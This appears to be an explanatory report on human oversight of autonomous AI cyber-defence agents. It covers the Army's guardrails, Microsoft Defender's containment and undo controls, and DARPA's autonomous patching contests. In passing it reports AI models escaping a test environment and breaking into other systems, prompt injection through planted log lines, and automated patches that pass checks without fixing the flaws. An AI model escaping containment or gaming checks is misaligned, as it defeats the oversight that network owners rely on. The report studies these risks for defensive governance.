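The task force then trains the agent for its role. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that each agent has a job qualification record and must meet the same training standard, just as a human operator would. The agent first works in a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot damage the live network. Agents that do well there move to the Army's part of the department's network.

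At Army Cyber Command, people give an AI agent a mission, and someone watches it work. Human operators check its results before the person and the agent move on to the next task, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. If the agent has made a mistake, they teach it the right way and it goes through training again. As agents improve, the command loosens the guardrails in small steps.

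Treating an agent like a new recruit is a cautious way to introduce the technology. Like a recruit, an agent shouldn't get the passwords to every server on its first day. Giving each agent one narrow job also makes it easier to notice when the agent does something else.

The comparison has limits, though. An examiner who watches a recruit handle ten cases well can reasonably expect sensible behaviour in the eleventh. An agent that handles the same ten cases well may then change its verdict because of a trivial difference, as GPT-4 did in the tests that Ghanem cites. A recruit's bad habit is also limited to one person, whereas 17 elements using copies of one agent could all make the same mistake at once.

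### Who carries the risk

In August, Eubank said, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He said humans remain responsible for all risk and are both "in and on the loop" each day.

The statement is clearer about responsibility than about control. An officer could carry all the risk for an agent that isolates computers without asking first, just as a commander does for a sentry who must decide alone whether to raise the alarm. The phrase "in and on the loop" also leaves control unclear, because an agent has to wait for a person in the loop but not for a person on it. Eubank did not divide the agents' tasks between the two.

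In October he added that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and credited the command's tight framework. That is encouraging, especially after a summer in which agents from leading AI companies had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. But the Army has not published how many missions the agents have completed, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. If an agent completes 300 similar missions without straying, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those missions would also be weak evidence of how the agent would behave under looser guardrails, so it needs a new record of good behaviour each time Eubank's staff loosen them.

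### What the Army has not disclosed

Officials have not said publicly whether the agents on the network are allowed to contain threats themselves, which is the biggest gap in the public account. They talk about agents that "hunt", which suggests that the agents look for intruders and report what they find. An agent that only reads logs can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but it won't cut off a hospital's computers. If it can also isolate a machine or disable an account, its mistakes can affect people outside Task Force Lexington.

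The Army has not explained how its staff undo an agent's actions either. The correction that Eubank describes is retraining, which changes the agent but does not reverse what it has done to the network. If an agent wrongly disables a logistics officer's account, retraining may prevent a repeat, but somebody still has to restore the account. Retraining is also a slow way to override an agent. An operator who sees it make a mistake needs to be able to forbid that action before the next training run.

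Other missing details would help show whether the oversight is effective, including how many agents each person watches, how long that person has to check a result, and what rank is needed to stop a mission. An officer can follow the steps of a single agent, but oversight could easily become nominal if the same officer watches 20 agents that all work faster than a person can read.

The Army has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An attacker who knew exactly when an agent isolates a machine could stay just below that threshold or trigger the isolation on purpose. But the Army could disclose that an undo procedure exists, and how often its staff practise it, without helping attackers much.

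### Controls that the Army has asked industry to build

The Army has been more open about a tool it wants to buy. According to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities after the April exercise and narrowed them down to three projects. One would let an existing detection system called Panoptic Junction act on the threats it finds, and another would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. The third, Project Griffin, is meant to produce the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON.

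Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces part of the call to industry. IRON is to read security alerts in near real time, separate real threats from false positives and automatically take defensive actions, such as isolating computers or blocking malicious traffic. It sends its commands through security products the Army already uses. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the controls bidders must provide, which closely match what a governable tool needs.

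| Control the Army asked for | What people could do with it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An audit trail, with a service ticket for every action | Review what the tool did | A ticket may record the action without enough of the reasons |
| Adjustable "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response | Override the tool's general readiness to act | The tool may be confident and wrong |
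| A "master kill switch" that works within seconds | Stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels | The tool may already have carried out many actions |
| An "undo" function | Reverse the commands the tool sent to other products | Reversing a command may not repair its effects |

The requirements go further than the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which mentions neither rollback nor a deadline. The undo function is the more important addition, because a kill switch does not reconnect computers that IRON has already isolated.

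Some commands will be harder to undo than others. IRON's planned functions range from temporarily blocking traffic at a firewall to installing patches for security holes. Removing a patch that has broken an application may get the application running again, but it also reopens the security hole.

For now, these are requirements for bidders. In October the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). There are no public test results yet. Pugh has said the tool will respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

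### Cyber Command's promise and the defence IT agency's estimate

Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command was testing several levels of human oversight at the time.

The promise rules out full autonomy, but it allows any level of human oversight from approving each action to glancing at a screen of completed ones. It is also one officer's statement to a journalist, and a later commander could change the policy without announcing it. The AI passage in the command's formal testimony to Congress, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), describes a five-year roadmap and a growing series of pilot projects. It emphasizes speed and scale and sets no limit on autonomy.

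Novotny also wants his operators to be able to switch between AI models from any supplier or country. This would reduce dependence on single vendors, a concern raised in the June presidential memorandum. But a new model may behave differently in the same job, so the command can't assume that test results from the old one still apply. Army Cyber Command, by contrast, has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs and partly because of concerns about the lack of AI governance.

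The Defense Information Systems Agency provides much of the department's IT. Brian Hermann, who runs its cyber programmes, has long favoured automating 75 to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work, MeriTalk reports. Operators would keep their jobs and concentrate on harder cases. The figure is Hermann's judgement of how much routine work could be automated and doesn't come from a trial.

Even a low error rate would matter at that scale. If AI handled 80% of the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs reports for large companies and got 1% of those 2,400 cases wrong, people would have 24 mistakes to find and correct every day, scattered among cases nobody planned to review. The department's own figures may be quite different, but the time saved would still depend partly on how easily people can find and undo the errors.

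Hermann proposes a gradual transition in which AI would at first write response rules for people to approve. Later, operators might let some rules take effect as soon as the AI writes them. Approving rules takes much less work than approving every action because one rule can cover thousands of actions, but this also means a bad approval can do more damage. For example, a rule that blocks all traffic from a range of addresses may look sensible but also block an allied headquarters that uses the same range.

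He also said the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions by itself at scale. It would first have to know how to accredit such decisions (formally certify them as acceptable) and be confident that an adversary had not hijacked the AI or "poisoned" it by corrupting what it learns from.

### The dispute over speed

The main argument for requiring less human approval is speed. If an attacker's agent moves to another computer every two minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to approve a response, the agent reaches five more computers before the officer approves it. Eubank calls it unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster". Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, says that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries attack at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents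 to work alongside human forces*. Hermann agrees that the department cannot rely on automation that always needs a "man in the loop".

The opposing argument is that commanders won't field an agent, however fast, unless they can predict what it will do and limit the damage if it goes wrong. An agent with access to the whole network is also a tempting target for attackers. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the Army more exposed than before.

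The same people often make both arguments. Eubank wants agents to act faster than people can, but also keeps them under tight guardrails. People disagree, and are sometimes inconsistent themselves, about which decisions a person has to make during an attack and which a person can make beforehand.

The case for acting quickly is strongest when the action is quick to reverse, such as isolating a clerk's laptop. Wrongly isolating a system that controls air defence radars could cause the very outage an attacker wanted, so a delay of several minutes may be worth the risk. The Army also needs a fast way to reverse an agent's actions, which is harder to automate than isolation. Otherwise, an agent could isolate 500 computers in a minute and staff could need a day to reconnect them.

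Approval is only one source of delay. Eubank distinguishes human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. An officer may spend nine minutes finding out who owns a server and one minute making the decision. In that case, a current list of owners and a duty officer with the authority to act would save more time than removing the officer's approval, without reducing the Army's control.

### The "control deficit"

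The Army Cyber Institute at West Point, also a partner in the April exercise, makes the fullest argument for the bounding side. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. The deficit has four parts: technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust, missing rules, and the risk of escalation when the same technology is used for both attack and defence.

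These problems make one another worse. Operators don't trust an agent whose decisions they can't follow, so organisations put off using it. Without experience of real use, officials write rules that are too strict or too loose. Adversaries adopt the technology anyway, which leaves less time to fix the technical weaknesses that caused the distrust. If this is right, the Army can't solve the problem with better software or better rules alone. Task Force Lexington's gradual approach looks like a practical place to start, because monitored missions give officials the experience they need to write later rules.

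The paper relies on expert judgement. The four researchers met weekly for three months, reviewed the literature, drew on their own experience and that of anonymous specialists, and chose together which challenges mattered most. They did not measure the deficit or test an agent, and they describe the work as interpretive. The paper is useful for learning what experienced military researchers worry about, but a commander can't use it to judge how large the deficit is or whether it is growing.

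Dotterrer and colleagues' claims about what agents can do need checking against newer evidence. They cite a test of multi-stage attacks on which GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, scored zero. They conclude that fully autonomous offensive operations against sophisticated adversaries will remain out of reach until agents become more consistent. But in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment found and exploited many previously unknown vulnerabilities and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also cites an analysis of an attack on Taiwan in which agents did everything from scouting government systems to extracting data, before turning to the government's IT suppliers.

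Both cases make the zero score look badly out of date, though neither proves that agents can defeat the best-defended military networks. They strengthen the argument for speed, because the attackers in the April scenario now seem less hypothetical. They also strengthen the argument for control, because OpenAI's models escaped containment while pursuing a narrow test task that nobody had intended as an attack.

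Parts of the paper's account of defensive agents are now dated. It concentrates on agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated networks. These are typically built for a network of fixed size and a fixed list of actions, so they need retraining when either changes. Agents based on language models are more flexible. Army Cyber Command has already moved its agents from the sandbox to a live network, at least to search it, though how well they search is not public.

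Language models process instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in material that an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. This weakness matters more when the agent has the power to act. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 90%. An intruder might add a line to a log file to convince the agent that a certain server is infected. A guardrail that forbids isolating that server without approval would still hold, provided that separate software enforces it and the agent cannot bypass it.

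The paper also argues that more human involvement is not always safer. It cites research suggesting that AI can act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a person in the loop, and may avoid mistakes that people make under stress. Tired officers can also judge badly. But an agent that usually decides better than an officer can still make a rare, enormous mistake, so the officer needs a way to stop it.

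### Attacks on other people's networks

Offensive agents are harder to govern because the operator usually can't repair what they break. According to documents Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Army Cyber Command is developing a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are meant to move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous".

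If an agent wipes a server that turns out to belong to a hospital, the Army has no access to the backups and cannot undo the other country's reaction. People therefore have to choose the target carefully and limit the agent in advance.

### The missing cyber strategy

The department's new cyber strategy, its first since 2023, could settle some of these questions. In June, Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, promised that it would set "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the force (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early September that officials had previewed a document emphasizing offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

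The department does not appear to have published the strategy by early December, so its position on autonomous defence is still unknown. In July, Sutton listed autonomous cyber defence among the problems the department was working on, and asked how to ensure it protects systems reliably without "creating new risks inside" (Lexington Institute, *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript*, 2026).

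## Microsoft Defender's automatic containment and its undo controls

Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security suite, already isolates computers and disables accounts automatically, and Microsoft publishes instructions for reviewing and reversing these actions. The Army's undo function and kill switch, by contrast, are still requirements in a pilot. Defender XDR uses sensors on computers and data about sign-ins, email and cloud applications. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) uses the suite in a laboratory study, partly because it leads its market. Because of that lead, its settings affect how a large number of SOCs supervise automated defence.

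### From an alert to a disabled account

Two parts of Defender act automatically. One, automated investigation, starts with a single alert, examines the suspicious items on the affected computer, and repairs what it can, for example by quarantining a file or stopping a service. Microsoft likens it to a "virtual analyst" who works around the clock.

Automatic attack disruption responds to whole attacks in progress. Microsoft says Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, then works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, and finally contains them. An odd sign-in may mean little by itself, but one followed by attempts to open files on a dozen servers looks much more like an intruder. The models behind these judgements include neural networks, decision trees and small language models. Microsoft trains and updates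 the models itself, so customers don't write the rules as they would for a playbook.

The main containment actions differ in where Defender applies the block and how the block ends.

| Action | What Defender does | How the action ends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | Cuts a computer off from the network, except for security services | By itself after a set time, or when an operator releases the computer |
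| Contain device | Makes other protected computers refuse to communicate with a suspicious one | When an operator releases the device |
| Contain user | Makes protected computers refuse an account's remote connections and end its open sessions | By itself within five days, or when an administrator undoes it |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory | When someone enables the account again |

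Automatic isolation is the newest of these. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft was previewing it for staff workstations. For critical machines, such as the domain controllers that check sign-ins on a Windows network, Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a gentler method in which Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so the machine keeps working.

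Defender can also act on a prediction. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an educational institution with a couple of thousand devices, in which the intruder abused Group Policy, the Windows mechanism for pushing settings to many computers at once. Defender's "predictive shielding" intervened before the intruder deployed any ransomware. At its Ignite conference in 2026, Microsoft announced a related feature that shields systems with unpatched vulnerabilities before and during attacks. Acting earlier can prevent more damage, but it gives the reviewer less evidence, because an attack stopped early looks much like a false positive.

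### Microsoft's own figures on speed and accuracy

At QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, according to Microsoft. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and choose isolation, 14 to start the procedure and 12 to complete it. The attacker reached no other machine, and QNET's analysts did not have to intervene.

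However, the 128 seconds are counted from the alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 1 and 53 minutes earlier, but according to a list of attack techniques on the same page, it was opened at about the time of the alert. Microsoft also chose to publish the QNET case, which was a success, and did not estimate how long an analyst would have taken.

Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions. It defines this as precision, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 detections that lead to containment are real attacks. At that rate, a firm with 20 containments a year would see a mistaken one about every five years. Microsoft calculates the figure from its own classification of customers' incidents and doesn't say how many actions it is based on. Precision also doesn't account for attacks that Defender misses.

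There is less independent evidence. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, ran their employer's automated attack software against a laboratory network of eight machines. In early trials, Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped so many of the attack steps that several runs in a row produced almost no data, partly because leftover alerts from earlier runs had raised the machines' risk scores. The study can't show how often Defender would lock out an innocent employee, because nobody was doing ordinary work on the network.

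### Five levels of automation

Administrators sort computers into groups and choose an automation level for each group. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels, which affect Defender's two automated parts differently.

| Level | Automated investigation | Attack disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Repairs without approval | Acts without approval |
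| Semi: core folders | Asks before changing core system folders | Acts without approval |
| Semi: non-temp folders | Repairs temporary and download folders, asks elsewhere | Acts without approval |
| Semi: all folders | Investigates, but asks before every repair | Acts without approval |
| No automated response | Does nothing | Does not contain the group's devices |

Microsoft notes in its setup instructions that the "semi" automation levels, which include "require approval for all folders", let attack disruption start without manual approval. Defender then needs a person's approval to quarantine one file but can cut off the whole computer without it, which leaves the person at most on the loop for the larger action. There is a case for this, since attack disruption is meant for urgent attacks and waits for stronger evidence. The setting's name is still misleading, because an administrator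 who picks it could easily believe that Defender will do nothing without permission.

Only the lowest automation level exempts a group of devices from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation. A hospital that uses it to keep its patient-record servers connected during a suspected attack therefore loses automatic file repairs on those servers.

Microsoft used to ask for approval by default. In a post on the company's blog, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, israelcohen (2021) announced that customers who had opted into previews would move from approving every repair to full automation. Microsoft reported in the post that customers on full automation had 40% more malware removed than those on lower levels. That figure counts successful removals, so it doesn't show whether full automation also made more mistakes. By 2026, full automation was the default, according to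 Prinos and Brush. Defender for Business customers can't change the setting, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

### What a reviewer can see

Most review happens in the Action center, a page with two lists. Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that the "Pending" list holds actions waiting for approval. An analyst can approve or reject them one at a time or in batches of the same type. Microsoft urges customers to clear the list quickly because an investigation can't finish until someone has decided on its pending actions. Batches save time, but they also make it easy to approve actions without checking each one.

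The "History" list is an audit log of completed actions and doesn't show whether an action is still in force. To check whether an account is still contained, an analyst has to open the incident's "Activities" tab, where a column, in preview, marks each action as active or inactive. The incident page also shows a tag and a yellow banner when attack disruption has acted, and a summary card that links to the affected assets.

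These displays help only if analysts think to look at them. In the spring of 2025, an employee at an unnamed organisation entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several machines. The analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the organisation's security leaders. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts the case, which comes from *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student research paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

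Prinos and Brush report that customers can't see how the classifier reached any single decision to contain a user, which is the largest gap in review. A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online that customers have "full visibility into actions taken", which may be true of the actions but not of the reasons for them. In the Singapore case, an analyst would see all three alerts but not which of them was decisive, and so could not tell whether the next business trip would cause the same problem.

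Defender's behaviour can also change between reviews. Prinos and Brush ran the same baseline test on 18 and 20 May 2026 without changing Defender's configuration, and the number of actions it blocked through user containment rose from 111 to 991. The figure counts blocked attempts, so one contained account that keeps trying to connect can produce hundreds. Alerts left over from earlier runs may also explain part of the rise, since the researchers only later began to clear them fully between runs. Even so, a firm that tests Defender thoroughly can't assume that it will respond the same way a month later.

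### What the undo button restores

Microsoft lists nine completed actions that staff can undo from the history, whether Defender or a person took them:

- isolating a device
- containing a device
- containing a user
- restricting which programs may run
- quarantining a file
- removing a registry key, which is a stored Windows setting
- stopping a service
- disabling a driver
- removing a scheduled task

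Disabling an account is not on the list, but staff can enable the account again from the incident page.

Microsoft's overview of attack disruption makes the broader claim that security teams can undo "all automatic actions". Teams can lift the blocks, but they can't reverse all of the effects. When Defender contains a user, it ends the user's remote desktop sessions and closes every program running in them. Undoing the containment lets the user connect again but doesn't restore unsaved work.

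Some actions that analysts can take through Defender cannot really be undone. The actions Microsoft lists include revoking an account's sessions, which makes the employee sign in again, and forcing a password change, which makes them choose a new password. An analyst can also permanently deactivate a malicious account held with Okta, another company's sign-in service.

Releasing an isolated computer can fail for technical reasons. Microsoft warns that computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and that computers behind a full VPN tunnel lose contact with Defender's cloud service. For computers that stop responding, Microsoft provides a script that forces the release. The script works only on certain versions of Windows and on the computer it was made for, and it expires after three days. Someone presumably has to get it onto a computer that has no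 working network connection, which is harder if the computer is far away.

An action can also affect more than its target machine. If an operator isolates a server running Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, every virtual machine on that server loses its network traffic too. The company may lose its website, payroll and booking system, even though the operator sees only one isolated device.

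Who is allowed to undo an action matters as much as whether an undo button exists. Only a Global Administrator can undo user containment, and Microsoft advises companies to reserve that role for emergencies, so an analyst on the night shift probably won't have it. Several lesser roles can re-enable a disabled account in Microsoft's cloud directory, so containment can require a higher role to reverse even though it is the milder action. Prinos and Brush add that software can't release contained users through Defender's programming interface. Staff have to do it by hand in the portal, which would be slow after a mistake that affected hundreds of people.

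Undoing a containment action too early is also dangerous, so Microsoft tells analysts to finish investigating before they release anything. A company's own software can also undo an action too early. For example, a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account may re-enable one that Defender has just disabled to stop an attacker.

### Exclusions and the off switch

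A Security Administrator can override Defender in advance by excluding accounts, groups of devices or internet addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft discourages all such exclusions. An exclusion would keep the employee in Singapore connected, but it covers every kind of suspicious behaviour, so a thief who later stole the password would benefit too. The documented steps include no end date, so someone has to remember to remove the exclusion after the trip.

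Exclusions do not cover responses triggered by custom detections, the rules that customers write themselves, according to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*. If a firm excluded its chief administrator's account from attack disruption, one of the firm's own rules could still disable the account.

To turn off attack disruption completely, a customer has to open a support case with Microsoft and explain why. Alerts continue after it is turned off. This process is poorly suited to emergencies, because if a faulty detector starts disabling accounts overnight, the customer has to wait for Microsoft. The Army, by contrast, has asked bidders for a kill switch that works within seconds. In the meantime, the customer could set every device group to "no automated response" and exclude its accounts, but only if an administrator with the right role is available.

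### When to act before anyone has looked

Defender's undo controls are imperfect, but they strengthen the case for letting the tool act before a person reviews the action. If staff can reverse a wrong action after half an hour, the mistake disrupts the firm for half an hour. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm an attacker could do while the tool waits for a person's approval.

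Suppose that an alarm sounds and a person needs t minutes to decide. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, D the damage that a real attacker does per minute of waiting, and C the cost of a wrong action. If the tool waits, the firm loses D·t when the attack is real and nothing when it isn't, so waiting costs p·D·t on average. If the tool acts immediately, the firm loses C when the alarm is false, so acting costs (1−p)·C on average. The tool should act at once if waiting costs more:

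p·D·t > (1−p)·C

This assumes that the action stops the attack completely, that it does no extra harm when the attack is real, and that the person would have decided correctly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm has a 90% chance of being true, a real attacker does £1,000 of damage a minute, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to respond. Waiting then costs £18,000 on average (0.9 × £1,000 × 20). If the tool wrongly isolates a computer, the firm loses £200 a minute for the 30 minutes it takes to notice and undo the mistake, or £6,000. Since the chance of a false alarm is 10%, isolating costs £600 on average, so the tool should act. Wrongly wiping a server that has no backup would cost £500,000, or £50,000 on average, so in that case the tool should wait.

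A slow undo can also change whether the tool should isolate the computer without waiting for the analyst. If the only person who can release the computer is away for a 60-hour weekend, a wrong isolation costs £720,000, and a tenth of that is £72,000. The tool should then wait, even though the action is the same and still has an undo button. The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare show that a firm also can't assume a rollback will work.

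Nobody knows exactly how likely an alarm is to be true (p), and this uncertainty matters much more for actions that staff can't undo. With the invented costs, the tool should isolate the computer if p is at least 24%, but wipe the server only if p is above about 96%. It should therefore wipe the server at Microsoft's figure of 99% but wait at 95%. Microsoft's figure is an average over many customers, and a firm whose staff travel constantly might have a lower one. A firm that can undo the action doesn't need to know whether its own figure is 99% or 90%, because the tool should act in both cases.

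The rule also doesn't cover attackers who provoke alarms on purpose. Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder active on several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain any more. The alarms were correct in that somebody was attacking, but the response did the damage, which can't happen under the rule's assumptions. The network was small and designed to test this weakness, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could repeat it in a large company. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and advises customers to keep attack disruption on. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that customers must tune such features carefully. A firm could exclude one emergency administrator account so that somebody can still re-enable the others, but that account would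 then be especially valuable to an intruder.

The rule also treats each alarm separately, although one faulty detector can affect many computers at once. Suppose it wrongly isolates 500 computers and a single analyst needs five minutes to release each one. The average computer then stays offline for about 21 hours and costs the firm about £250,000. A tenth of that is £25,000, more than the £18,000 that waiting would cost, so the tool should have waited. If a circuit breaker stopped the tool after 50 isolations, the average computer would be offline for about two hours, and acting first would again be better.

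## DARPA's contests in cyber defence without people

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has held two contests in which software had to find and repair security flaws without human help. The finals, in 2016 and 2025, are unusually well-documented examples of full autonomy because outsiders could study the data and several teams explained their own failures. The software repaired flawed programs rather than hunting for intruders on an office network, so the contests resemble automatic patching more than the containment that Defender carries out.

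### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system received the same programs and had to find flaws in them, patch its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. The machines were air-gapped, with no outside connection, so their builders could not step in. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains that human help was also grounds for disqualification in the earlier qualifying round.

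Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the contest. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by the company's chief executive (Brumley, 2018), describes how it worked. When Mayhem received a program, it first generated tests that recorded how the program normally behaved. It then looked for flaws, partly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. For each flaw, it wrote several candidate patches, reran the tests on each, and chose which one to install.

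Mayhem needed those tests because DARPA scored each patched program on whether it kept its original functions and how much it had slowed down, as well as on security. Scoring security alone would have favoured programs that did nothing, since they are perfectly secure. Brumley estimates that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might do better to keep running the flawed original, unless an opponent seemed to be attacking it. DARPA also passed each patch to the rival machines, which could copy it or look for a way around it. The contest lasted more than 95 rounds.

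Rubeus, a machine built by a team from the defence company Raytheon, installed a patch that used so much processor time that other services on its server slowed down. According to Computerworld, Rubeus later removed the patch and left the flaw open. It could roll back the patch without a person because the damage showed up in a score that it could read.

Mayhem did almost nothing for about the last 30 rounds. *The Only Winning Move* (2016), an analysis of the contest's raw data, attributes this to the machine taking too long to receive data. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* describes a crash followed by an unexplained recovery. Mayhem still won, even though nobody could repair it during play. It had done well in the early rounds, and a machine that has stopped changing its programs can't lose more points by breaking them. The same failure would be far more serious on a real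 network, since attackers would keep looking for new flaws after the defence stopped.

DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the human tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention held the same week. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it led some human teams for two of the three days. Its methods also depended heavily on the contest. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the 2016 systems handled only predefined program formats and types of flaw.

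### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

The second contest, which began in 2023, used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, and their systems could now use large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, having examined the contest database and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers were on the winning team or worked for the organisers, but they are frank about what went wrong.

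Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. For about 143 hours, the systems worked without human help on copies of 24 projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the copies. Some tasks covered a project's whole code and others only a recent change to it.

| What a system could submit | Points |
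|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail, which proves that the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's alert is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late answers earned as little as half the points. Wrong answers reduced a system's total for the task, but only slightly. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of that total.

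Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 patched flaws were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. DARPA's announcement mistakenly gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, and Ghanem repeats the error. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, they submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

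DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, even a verdict on one alert, so this is not the price of a patch. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system patched. This overestimates what one team would need, because the teams often duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws.

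### How the machines failed

Much of the final ranking depended on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Both Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, scored well early on and then largely stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. An engineer might have kept both systems in the contest by clearing a full disk, but the rules did not allow people to intervene. Another system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the computer that assigned its work, never recovered, and finished with 9.6 points.

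The systems also wrote incorrect patches that looked right. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching programs, one of them Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and had experts read the patches. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but 20 of them were wrong. Of the other program's 57 such patches, 26 were wrong. Some patches prevented the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

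The two leading contest systems did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Newer models still write faulty patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without changing how the software behaved. The researchers chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or false information, so the result is weak evidence about routine bugs. Both models now have successors.

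### When the findings reached real maintainers

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 found and 11 patched, and the patched ones were all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 found and 12 patched.

People at a security firm, Ada Logics, then tested every suspected flaw before anyone told the maintainers, the developers (often volunteers) who look after open-source projects. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the firm reproduced 27. Some of these were real bugs but not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect any type of error when the software processes a document, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count as a security problem. Maintainers had already fixed other flaws by the time the firm reproduced them. Several reports came with a machine-written patch, but Woeste doesn't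 say how many of those patches the maintainers accepted.

Apache POI's rule illustrates what the contest systems lacked. Software can confirm that code crashes, but whether the crash matters depends on what the maintainers have promised their users. The maintainers may have written those promises down in a document that no contest system read.

### Adoption in 2026

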